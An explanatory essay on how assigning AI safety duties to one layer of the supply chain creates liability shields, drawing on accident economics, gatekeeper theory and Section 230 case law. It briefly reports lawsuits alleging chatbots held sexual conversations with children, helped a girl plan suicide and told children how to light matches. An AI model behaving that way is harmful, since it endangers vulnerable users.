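# How assigning safety duties to one layer of the AI stack creates liability shields

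## The layers of an AI product and how a duty on one can excuse another

An AI product usually reaches its user through several companies. One trains a model, another builds an app around it, another runs the store that distributes the app, and another supplies the phone's operating system. This chain of suppliers is called the AI stack, and each position in it is a layer. When a product harms someone, companies at more than one layer could often have prevented the harm. But laws on AI safety and on children's use of apps tend to assign a particular duty to a single layer, and companies at the other layers may then have grounds, good or bad, to deny responsibility. A liability shield is any rule, definition, contract term or argument that lets a company avoid responsibility for a harm it could have reduced.

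Suppose a small company owns a companion chatbot, an app in which users hold long and often romantic conversations with an invented character. The company rents the model that writes the character's lines from a model provider and sends it each message through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. A twelve-year-old installs the app on a phone from an app store, and the conversations soon turn sexual.

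A real lawsuit from December 2026 comes close to this. Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm*, reports that a California mother is suing Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of a chatbot app called PolyBuzz, over the app's sexual conversations with her nine-year-old daughter. The mother alleges that YouTube, which Google owns, showed the girl an advertisement for the app on an account associated with a child under 13. She also alleges that Google's store let the girl download the app although it was rated 17 and over, and that the girl told the chatbot early on that she was under 13. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, each company had information about the girl's age, in different places, and neither acted on it.

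### What each layer can see and change

The model provider decides what the model will and won't write in every app built on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from generating prohibited content, work more reliably when the provider builds them than when each downstream developer builds its own. A provider can also cut off a customer. In 2025 a watchdog group found that Kumma, an AI teddy bear, would discuss sexually explicit subjects. The toy ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and also told children how to light matches, according to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that OpenAI suspended the toy's developer and said it monitors and enforces its rules on everyone who uses its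 API.

But a model provider sees only the text it receives from an app, and that text may pass through an intermediary first. According to the public *AI Disclaimer* of VikiViki, a character-chat app, users' messages go either directly to a model company such as OpenAI or through a gateway that forwards requests to several such companies.

The app developer sees far more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Noé Campo, who built a companion site called Seewa AI alone in three weeks and can read every conversation on it. Campo chooses which characters free users may talk to, limits them to ten messages a day, and built a system that sends inactive users emails such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Another developer, Minh Luong, let users of the OpenCharacter platform plug in their own models, including open-source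 ones without their safety guardrails. With such a model, no model provider can suspend anyone.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers, the organisations that adapt a model for a particular use, are often smaller and less technically capable than the company that trained it. Yet they control how the model is adapted in the settings where harm occurs.

An app store's operator can see that an app was downloaded and what its age rating is. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *App Store Accountability Act* (2026), a study of a bill before that state's legislature, the rating comes from a questionnaire that the developer fills in and no one independently confirms. The study also finds that developers have a financial reason to rate low, because a higher rating means a smaller audience. A store can refuse an app or block a child from it, but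 it cannot change how the app's character behaves. In *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, Winecoff and Cooper (2026) treat this as the main limit on stores and operating systems, which can allow or block an app as a whole, while only its developer can change its design, notifications or moderation.

The operating system sits beneath all the apps on the phone. It can prompt the user for a birth date during device setup and then send each app an age signal, a message giving the user's age bracket. It has little view of what the chatbot writes. According to the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body with an interest in more age checks, the operating system has information about the device or account, the store has information about a download, and the service has information about the content the person is trying to reach.

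One company may occupy several layers. In November 2026 lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide over months of use on a school-issued Chromebook. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), which comes from the plaintiff's side, Google supplied both the model and the search product in which the girl found it. Google also makes the Chromebook's operating system. A defendant that occupies several layers has fewer other companies to blame.

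Statutes that hold "the developer" liable can mean different companies. In American bills about AI models, "developer" usually means the company that trains the model. In the app-store laws, it means a person who owns or controls an app, according to the law firm McDermott's *App store accountability acts*. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, which could describe the companion-app company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, therefore adds the term "upstream provider" for the supplier of the component that failed.

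### Duty, liability and immunity

A regulatory duty is an obligation that the state enforces through fines or court orders. Civil liability is what a company owes to a person it has injured, who must bring a claim. Companies often face both. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. But not every law lets an injured person sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce Alabama's app-store law, while California's companion chatbot law lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Civil penalties generally go to the state, rather than to a family with therapy bills.

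Immunity protects a defendant from a claim that someone could otherwise bring. It is easy to confuse with having no duty. Suppose a statute requires chatbot companies, but not app stores, to warn users. A store has no duty under that statute, but a parent can still argue that it was negligent under ordinary tort law. If the statute also bars suits against stores, the parent cannot bring that negligence claim.

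A duty on one layer therefore does not by itself excuse anyone else. If a law requires app stores to check ages but imposes no duty on chatbots, the chatbot company keeps its ordinary duties of care unless something else releases it from them.

### Six routes from a duty to an excuse

1. An express safe harbour is a statutory promise that a party meeting stated conditions will not face liability. California's and Colorado's age-signal laws both contain one for good-faith errors in the signal, according to the Virginia study.

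2. A law may let one layer rely on information from another instead of finding it out for itself. In Louisiana, the same study notes, app developers may treat the app store's signal as satisfying their own duty to obtain a parent's consent.

3. A definition may leave a layer out. A 2026 text of the Colorado General Assembly's bill on conversational AI puts its duties on the "operator" and provides that an app store does not become one "solely because" it gives access to such a service.

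4. A rule may transfer the responsible role from one company to another. Under the EU AI Act, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains, a deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider in law.

5. Federal law may displace state law, which American lawyers call preemption. A federal app-store bill from 2025 would override the state statutes and end the private lawsuits that Texas and Utah allow, according to Jones (2025), in *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle*.

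6. A company may point to a contract, or argue that somebody else caused the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) imagines a chatbot that misses a prompt about a school shooting followed by searches for a school's map and nearby gun shops, and moves responsibility from the model's developer towards the designer who cut the chatbot's memory between turns.

Safe harbours and reliance overlap in practice, but reliance changes what a company has to do, whereas a safe harbour changes what happens when the result is wrong. Botkin, Hutchins and Candela (2026), in *State Age Verification Mandates Could Redefine COPPA Risk for General Audience Apps*, describe how the question for an app moves from "do we ask age?" to what it does when the platform supplies the answer. (COPPA is the federal law on children's data.) California's extra chatbot protections for minors apply only when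 the operator "knows" that the user is under 18, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. The app company would find it hard to plead ignorance if the platform's signal marked the twelve-year-old as a child, but if the signal marked her as an adult because someone typed in the wrong birth date, the company could argue that it didn't know she was a minor.

Small differences in a definition's wording change who the law covers. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to people in California. A model provider that only rents out its model has a good argument that it is not an operator. The definition has no exception for app stores, though, so a plaintiff might argue that a store is one. The Arizona Legislature's bill closes that gap with an exclusion much like Colorado's, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational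 AI Services Act*. The word "solely" in these exclusions still leaves some room for dispute, because a store whose parent company also advertised the app to a child has arguably done more than provide access.

### How strong a shield is

Immunity written into law is the strongest kind of liability shield. The best-known example is Section 230, the 1996 American statute that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. A safe harbour also gives immunity, but only while the company meets its conditions. If good faith is one of those conditions, the parties may still dispute what the company knew and when, which is much of what they would have disputed without the safe harbour.

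Other defences may or may not succeed in court, and the typical one is causation. The model provider says that the app company wrote the character, and the app company says that the model wrote the words. Both statements can be true without settling the case. In the school-shooting example, responsibility shifts only partly, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* states that the shift "grades" responsibility without dissolving it. On companion apps, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly attributes the risks of chatbots to both the underlying language model and the design features around it. If the app company has contracted to cover the model provider's losses, the contract determines which of them finally pays, but it does not generally bind a child who never signed it.

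The public disclaimer is the weakest shield. VikiViki's page states that the company behind the app does not "develop or directly control the underlying AI models". That may well be accurate, and the page names the model suppliers because an Apple store rule requires it. But a statement on a website doesn't create immunity, and this one doesn't address what the company did control, such as the characters and the choice of model. Such pages are also not always reliable, as when Seewa AI told its users that all conversations were encrypted while Campo was reading them.

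Recording which company owns each layer of an AI system may do little to settle who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of these owners, but states that listing a downstream company as an owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

### Why legislators choose one layer

One good reason to assign a duty to a single layer is that everyone then knows who is responsible for it. Winecoff and Cooper criticise bills in New York and Illinois that place identical obligations on device makers, operating systems and app stores. Three companies behind one phone could each be unsure which of them must run a given check, or could send an app conflicting ages for the same user.

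Enforcement is also easier against a few large companies. Google's store carries more than 1.8 million apps and Apple's nearly 2 million, according to figures cited by Winecoff and Cooper, and supporters of app-store duties call the stores a "chokepoint". With a single check, small developers don't each have to pay for their own, and families don't have to repeat it for every app. Economists make a related argument that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

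Fewer checks should also mean fewer companies holding identity documents, which is an important advantage. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 accounts through an outside vendor. The Virginia study acknowledges that one central check would reduce how many parties hold such data, but it also warns that large stores of documents make a breach worse.

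The companies making these arguments stand to gain from them. Meta, X and Snap praised Utah's law, saying parents want a "one-stop shop", which Apple or Google would have to run. Google opposed the Utah and Texas approach and supported California's, which requires less of it. Biometric Update's *Regulations, but not for us* describes the debate as bouncing around the tech stack, and New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* reads the social media companies' position as an attempt to move liability elsewhere. A single check may still be cheaper, even if the companies arguing for it are self-interested.

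The argument supports giving one layer the job of checking ages, but not releasing the other layers from their other duties. Winecoff and Cooper compare the app developer to a restaurant, which relies on farmers and distributors but is still responsible to its customers for safe food. They worry that a duty on app stores would let developers avoid the design decisions that protect children. Tews (2026), in *Parents Over Platforms*, agrees that the risk lies in the experience an app offers, not in access to it. A store check also misses anyone who reaches a product without going through the store. Barmann cites a reviewer who found that PolyBuzz's website did not ask users to verify their age.

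But the restaurant comparison assumes the restaurant has insurance. When the Bureau spoke to Campo, Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and brought in roughly $100 a month. The person with the most control over that chatbot could pay almost nothing to a family that won in court, so the family's compensation would depend largely on whether it could still bring a claim against the model provider.

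## Who should take care: the economics of accidents and gatekeepers, 1960s to 1980s

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the amount of harm would be the same no matter whom the law held liable. Bargaining does cost something, and much of the later economics of accident law is about the consequences. That work gives a fairly exact account of when a legislature can put a duty on one layer and excuse another without making people less safe.

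### Bargaining over harm

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, and refusing means giving up $3. The steer costs its owner $3 either way, so liability changes who is richer but not the size of the herd or the amount of crops lost. According to the modern version of the Coase theorem in Medema (2020), resources will go to their efficient uses however the law first distributes the rights, provided people are rational and transactions cost nothing.

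Coase also held that harm is reciprocal. Cattle can eat crops only where someone has planted them, and a rule that protects the farmer harms the cattle-raiser. Similarly, when a chatbot needs both a model and an app to do damage, asking which one caused the harm doesn't settle which one should change.

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The parents of the twelve-year-old with the companion chatbot can't pay the model provider for a better filter, and probably don't know which company it is. But the model provider and the app developer already have a contract. So Coase's result has some chance of holding between two companies in the AI stack, and almost none between those companies and the people they harm. Coase noted that where one firm owns both layers,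 a management decision replaces the bargain.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi considered cases where bargaining fails. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. One way to do this is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

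In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out a formula under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The court has to make this comparison itself. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that the court instead ask which party was best placed to make the comparison and act on it, and hold that party liable whether or not it had been careless. This approach is attractive for AI because a judge would not need to know what a good content filter costs, since the company that bears the loss has every reason to find out.

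Supporters of single-layer duties rely on this idea when they say that an app store can check a user's age more cheaply than a million developers can. They may be right about the cost, but the cheapest cost avoider is a single party, and some accidents call for care from two parties.

### When two parties can both prevent the harm

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and William Landes and Richard Posner's *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987) analyze how the law should treat accidents that more than one party could help prevent, usually the injurer and the victim. For example, a driver can slow down and a pedestrian can look before crossing. If the driver always pays in full, the pedestrian has no financial reason to look. The law can provide one by reducing or refusing compensation to a careless pedestrian. Landes and Posner distinguish accidents in which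 both parties should take care ("joint care") from those in which only one should ("alternative care").

The same reasoning works for two suppliers who can both prevent harm to someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a model provider (upstream) and an app developer (downstream) can each spend $20,000 on safety, and the harm would be $1,000,000. The aim is to minimize the sum of spending on care and expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability).

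| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Upstream only | 4% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Downstream only | 5% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The model provider is the cheapest cost avoider here, because the total is $60,000 if only the provider takes care and $70,000 if only the developer does. A legislature looking for a single responsible layer would therefore be right to choose the provider, but if it excused the developer, the total would be $10,000 higher than necessary.

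If the probability of an accident when both take care is 3.5% instead of 1%, care by both costs $40,000 and leaves $35,000 of expected harm. The total of $75,000 is worse than if either one alone took care. The best arrangement is then for only the provider to take care, so a law that excuses the developer is a good one.

The test is therefore whether the second layer's care saves more than it costs, given the care the first layer already takes. In the original case, the developer's care costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of harm from 4% to 1%, which saves $30,000. In the altered case, it lowers the chance only to 3.5%, which saves $5,000. The savings would equal the cost if the developer's care lowered the chance to 2%. The cost should also include enforcing the second duty.

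It matters which layer comes first. In the altered case, a legislature that began with the developer would stop there, with a total of $70,000, because the provider's care would cost $20,000 and save only another $15,000. The cheapest cost avoider is therefore still worth finding, so that the legislature can start with that layer and then use the test to decide whether to add a duty for another.

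In practice, the answer depends on how the two safeguards interact. If they failed independently, the provider's care would cut the risk to four tenths of its original level and the developer's would halve what remained, leaving exactly 2%. The risk falls below that only if one safeguard makes the other more effective. An app developer might achieve this by telling the model provider which users are children, so that the provider can apply a stricter filter to their conversations. Two safeguards that fail for the same reason reduce the risk less. If an app store and an app both rely on the birth date that a child typed in during setup, a false date defeats both, and the second check adds little. So a law that excuses an app from repeating the store's age check may well pass the test, but a law that excuses the app from designing its characters with children in mind probably fails it.

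### What a contract can repair

The parties may be able to bargain away the $10,000 loss in the original example, as in Coase's cattle-raiser example. Suppose the law makes the model provider pay for all the harm and excuses the developer. If the provider alone takes care, it expects to spend $60,000. If the developer took care as well, the provider would expect to spend only $30,000, made up of $20,000 for its own care and $10,000 in expected damages. It would therefore pay up to $30,000 for care that costs the developer $20,000. The deal would give them $10,000 to share, so they have reason to make it if bargaining costs less than that.

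Coase's list of bargaining costs includes inspection, which is probably the main expense here. A model provider can add a safety clause to its standard terms for almost nothing, but it would then have to find out whether thousands of small developers comply. If nobody checks, the clause may not change what any of them does.

The repair also depends on the provider bearing the loss. Suppose instead that the law requires the provider to spend $20,000 on care and grants it immunity once it has done so. The provider spends no more than that, and the remaining $40,000 of expected harm falls on users. The provider would gain nothing by paying the developer to reduce that harm. The provider's duty and the developer's exemption are unchanged, but now neither company has a reason to write the contract. A safe harbour for the layer with the duty can therefore do more damage than the exemption for the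 layer without one.

Ordinary negligence law, with no exemption for anyone, gives both companies a reason to take care without a contract. If only the provider is careful, the developer alone is liable and expects to pay $40,000, so it is better off spending $20,000 on care. If only the developer is careful, the provider expects to pay $50,000, so it is also better off taking care. This assumes that courts know what reasonable care is and that both companies can pay. Even when both are careful, users bear the remaining $10,000 of expected harm. Shavell pointed out that firms under a negligence rule may therefore do too much of a risky activity, however carefully they do it. For example, the companies would sell a chatbot worth $45,000 to them because they would count only the $40,000 cost of care, even though the full cost, including harm to users, is $50,000.

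In the worst case, both layers can gain immunity by taking a token step, such as adding a warning page that hardly anyone reads. Neither company then has a financial reason to take real care. The chance of harm stays at 10%. The total cost is at least $100,000, twice what it would be if both took care, and users bear nearly all of it.

American law has generally not let compliance with a regulation shield a company from liability. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* cites the federal vehicle safety statute, under which meeting a safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". A carmaker that fits the required brakes can still be negligent. A safe harbour that protects a company for completing a checklist reverses that rule, so it ought to require steps that reduce the risk.

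### A defendant too poor to pay

All of this assumes that a liable company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will treat it as $30,000, since that is the most they can lose. Such people take too little care and enter risky businesses too readily. Shavell proves that under strict liability, a person with few enough assets takes no care.

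The example shows how much a developer must own for liability to make care worthwhile. If the model provider is careful and the app developer is strictly liable for any harm that still occurs, a careless developer has a 4% chance of losing everything it owns and a careful one has a 1% chance. Care takes effort worth $20,000 but, as in Shavell's model, doesn't use up the developer's assets. It reduces the developer's expected loss by 3% of those assets, which is more than $20,000 only if the developer owns more than about $667,000. Under a negligence rule the threshold falls to $500,000, because a careful developer escapes liability altogether. This fits Shavell's general finding that negligence gives poor defendants a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A companion site like Seewa AI, which brings in $100 a month, falls far short of either threshold.

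Such a developer will not want insurance either. A person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Incorporation makes the problem worse because it usually protects the owner's house and savings from claims as well. Hansmann and Kraakman write in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that limited liability is generally acknowledged to encourage excessive risk-taking.

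Shavell considers several remedies, each with a drawback. Compulsory insurance works if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums to match, but if they can't, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care. An insurer could easily verify that a chatbot has an age check, but would find it harder to judge whether the developer keeps adjusting the characters to hold lonely users' attention. A minimum asset requirement shuts out some firms that ought to be in business. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of harm, but so rarely that the expected loss is only $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the right to operate might not have $2 million in the bank. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) covers both measures in more detail. Direct safety regulation can secure the right precautions,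 but when a firm that only has to follow the rules decides whether to enter the business, it still ignores the harm that remains despite those precautions.

The remaining civil remedy is to extend liability to a richer party with some relationship to the injurer. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The best economic argument against excusing a model provider from liability is that it usually has the assets and, if it can suspend customers, some of that control.

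The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman surveys the objections in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), which is mainly about firms' liability for their employees. If the richer party can't monitor the poorer one, making the richer party liable may do nothing for safety, and may even reduce it by lowering what the poorer party expects to pay. Kraakman credits Jennifer Arlen with a second objection, that a firm may avoid looking for misconduct if its findings would help a plaintiff sue it. A model provider that searched developers' traffic for signs of child users could create such evidence. Liability for failing to monitor reasonably would suit the provider better than liability for everything its customers do, but it would leave victims with more of the loss.

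### Gatekeepers

An app store's power over a chatbot lies in refusing to distribute it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name gatekeeper liability to liability imposed on private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation. The standard cases are accountants and lawyers whose clients need their help to sell securities. Kraakman set four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes:

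1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter the people responsible for it.
2. Gatekeepers don't already have enough private reason to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties. For an age check, this includes the inconvenience and loss of privacy for every adult who has to prove their age.

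App stores are a mixed case. A developer with no money and no fear of lawsuits meets the first condition, but a large social media company, which has plenty to lose, probably doesn't. The third condition causes the most trouble. Kraakman stresses that wrongdoers may get around an honest gatekeeper by finding a more obliging one. A companion app that a store rejects can still operate as a website, and a developer suspended by one model provider can switch to an open-source model. A child may therefore still reach the chatbot even if the gatekeeper does everything the law requires.

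The fourth condition depends on what the gatekeeper has to detect. According to Zittrain, Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who watch over and influence a client through a long relationship. An app store that blocks a child from an adult-rated app is a bouncer, and can do that easily. It would have to be a chaperone to judge whether a chatbot's manner is harming a particular child, and it can't be one without seeing the conversations.

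Kraakman presents gatekeeper liability as a supplement to penalties on the primary wrongdoer, so his article does not support a law that puts a duty on the app store and releases the developer. Releasing a developer who has nothing to lose would weaken deterrence only a little, but the same exemption would also cover rich companies that liability does influence. Later proposals have also added duties to existing liability. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines one by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would have gatekeepers report suspicious conduct by their clients to regulators. A report would satisfy that duty, but existing liability would remain. A duty on app stores to send an age signal could work in the same way.

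Lawmakers have since extended the gatekeeper strategy well beyond lawyers and accountants. Van Loo (2020) describes large companies as the administrative state's "newest gatekeepers". One product may also have several gatekeepers. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticizes earlier theory for assuming either a single gatekeeper or several who could each prevent the wrong alone. In securities deals, gatekeepers often depend on one another to deter fraud. Tuch treats them like joint wrongdoers and finds that splitting the work among them leaves gaps. An app store and an operating system that share the job of establishing a child's age are in much the same position.

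### The theory applied to AI suppliers

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models an AI supply chain. A general-purpose developer first chooses how safe and how capable its technology will be. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, and they split the revenue as agreed beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. The paper finds that a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no regulation at all, because the general-purpose developer can leave more of the safety work to a specialist that now has to reach the minimum anyway. Suitable standards for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can then count on the other's effort.

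This goes further than the $1,000,000 example, where excusing one layer gives up an improvement but doesn't make the other layer less careful. But it relies on the strong assumptions that safety is a single quantity to which both companies contribute, that penalties are strict enough to make firms comply, and that the companies can bargain over revenue in advance. The result is a warning about weak duties on one layer, and doesn't show that any existing law has backfired.

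Cristian Trout argues for a single responsible layer in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The precedent is nuclear power, where the law makes the plant's operator liable for an accident. Developers of the most advanced AI models would likewise be exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Trout exempts everyone else deliberately, and the theory gives this some support because the loss stays with a party that can pay and has a reason to bargain with the others for more care. But someone else would bear any loss above the limit, and the scheme needs insurers who can judge how careful a developer is, which was Shavell's condition for compulsory insurance to work. The proposal also covers only catastrophes, so it would not apply to a chatbot that harms one child.

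## Section 230: immunity for the intermediary, 1996 to 2026

Kraakman's gatekeepers are liable if they fail to stop misconduct they could have prevented. Congress chose nearly the opposite rule for the internet. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the person who writes a harmful post remains liable for it, but the company that carries the post is usually not liable, even if it knew about the post and could easily have deleted it. Whether AI companies can use this immunity depends largely on who counts as the author of a chatbot's words.

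### The penalty for moderating

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Money Talk, a bulletin board on the online service Prodigy, accused the investment bank Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The bank sued Prodigy. Three years earlier a federal court had ruled for a rival service, CompuServe, in a similar case because CompuServe did not review what it carried. Prodigy, by contrast, had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. A New York court held in 1995 that Prodigy was therefore a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. Together, the two decisions gave online services a legal reason to stop moderating.

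Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty. Its central provision, subsection (c)(1), bars anyone from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Subsection (c)(2) separately protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. An app store that rejects a companion chatbot could rely on (c)(2) if the chatbot's developer sued.

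The good-faith requirement appears only in (c)(2). In effect, (c)(1) is an unconditional safe harbour, since a host doesn't have to moderate, warn its users or read complaints to qualify. But the immunity has never covered federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has not covered certain claims about sex trafficking.

Courts apply (c)(1) through a three-part test, which the Northern District of California's *In Re* (2025), a ruling on casino-style games in app stores, sets out. A defendant is immune if:

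1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app store;
2. the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information at issue came from another information content provider.

The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A single post can therefore have several providers, and a company that helped create the post has no immunity for it.

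### When the host knows

Holding the author liable does little for a victim who can't find the author. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts joking about the attack, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained and AOL removed the post, but others followed. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. Nobody identified the culprit, so Zeran sued AOL.

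Under older defamation law, a bookshop was not liable for the books it sold unless it knew, or had reason to know, that they were defamatory. Zeran argued that AOL was like a bookshop that knew. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. It treated distributors as a kind of publisher, so (c)(1) protected AOL whether or not it had been notified. The court reasoned that if notice made a service liable, the service would have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone complained about, and people could then silence posts they disliked by complaining.

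This worry is sensible for a single disputed post but much less persuasive when the warnings are numerous and plainly true. In a later case, a former boyfriend of Matthew Herrick used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Grindr received about a hundred complaints, and by Calabresi's test it was clearly the cheapest cost avoider. A federal appeals court nevertheless held in 2019 that Section 230 barred Herrick's main claims.

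### Contribution, design and recommendation

Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to give their preferences on the same points for a housemate. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done this by writing the questions and requiring answers, so it lost immunity for that content. It kept immunity for the "Additional Comments" box, where users could write what they liked. A website that loses immunity only has to defend the case, and Roommates.com won four years later because the court decided that the housing law did not cover the choice of a housemate.

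*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a different way around the immunity. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road. Their parents alleged negligent design. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because the claim treated Snap as a product designer, and Snap could have removed the filter without editing users' posts.

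Plaintiffs have since presented many complaints about content as complaints about design, with mixed results. The casino ruling cites the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Doe v. Grindr*, which upheld immunity against a product claim because the challenged features connected users. It also cites a 2024 decision that rejected the design claims against Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, but allowed misrepresentation claims because these rested on the company's own statements. A company that promises safety can therefore face a claim it would have avoided by making no promise.

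Courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Many people expected the Supreme Court to narrow the immunity in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but, as the Mass Law Blog recounts, it resolved the case on other grounds. The Court had found in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar facts did not amount to aiding terrorism, so little remained of the family's claim for Section 230 to block.

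In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, narrowed the immunity. TikTok's feed had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "blackout challenge", and she died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's curation of posts as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and therefore not information from another provider. But choosing and arranging other people's work is what publishers do. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes earlier decisions that compared recommendations to an editor's choice of where to place a story. If every such choice makes the content the publisher's own, (c)(1) protects very little.

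Courts in California still mostly take the older view. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg held in *Suddeth v. Meta* in March 2026 that Section 230 protected Meta's algorithmic promotion of fraudulent investment advertisements. In the PolyBuzz lawsuit, Google could cite that decision against the claim that YouTube showed the chatbot's advertisement to a nine-year-old, and the mother could cite *Anderson*. State courts may also rule differently. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) reads a Massachusetts high court decision against Meta as severely limiting, or perhaps eliminating, the immunity in that state.

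### App stores and the casino cases

An app store looks much like a host because it carries software that other companies wrote. The most important test of its immunity concerns apps that imitate slot machines, in which players buy virtual chips with real money and can never cash them out. The plaintiffs, one of whom estimates having spent $220,000, are suing Apple, Google and Meta, which keep 30% of each purchase and require such apps to use their payment systems.

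In 2022 Judge Edward Davila divided the complaint into three theories. He held that Section 230 barred the theories that the companies had promoted the apps in their stores and had helped developers increase their revenue, but not the theory that they had processed illegal gambling payments. The Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal because Davila had ruled on theories instead of specific claims, and the companies then sought dismissal again.

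Davila's September 2025 ruling reached the same result using *Calise v. Meta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that requires courts to ask where a defendant's legal duty comes from and what it obliges the defendant to do. The gambling laws apply equally to PayPal and Stripe, which publish nothing, so the duty did not come from publishing. It also did not force the companies to monitor apps, because they could stop processing payments themselves and let developers use outside firms. This might cost them billions of dollars, but in Davila's view a duty requires monitoring only if there is no other way to comply.

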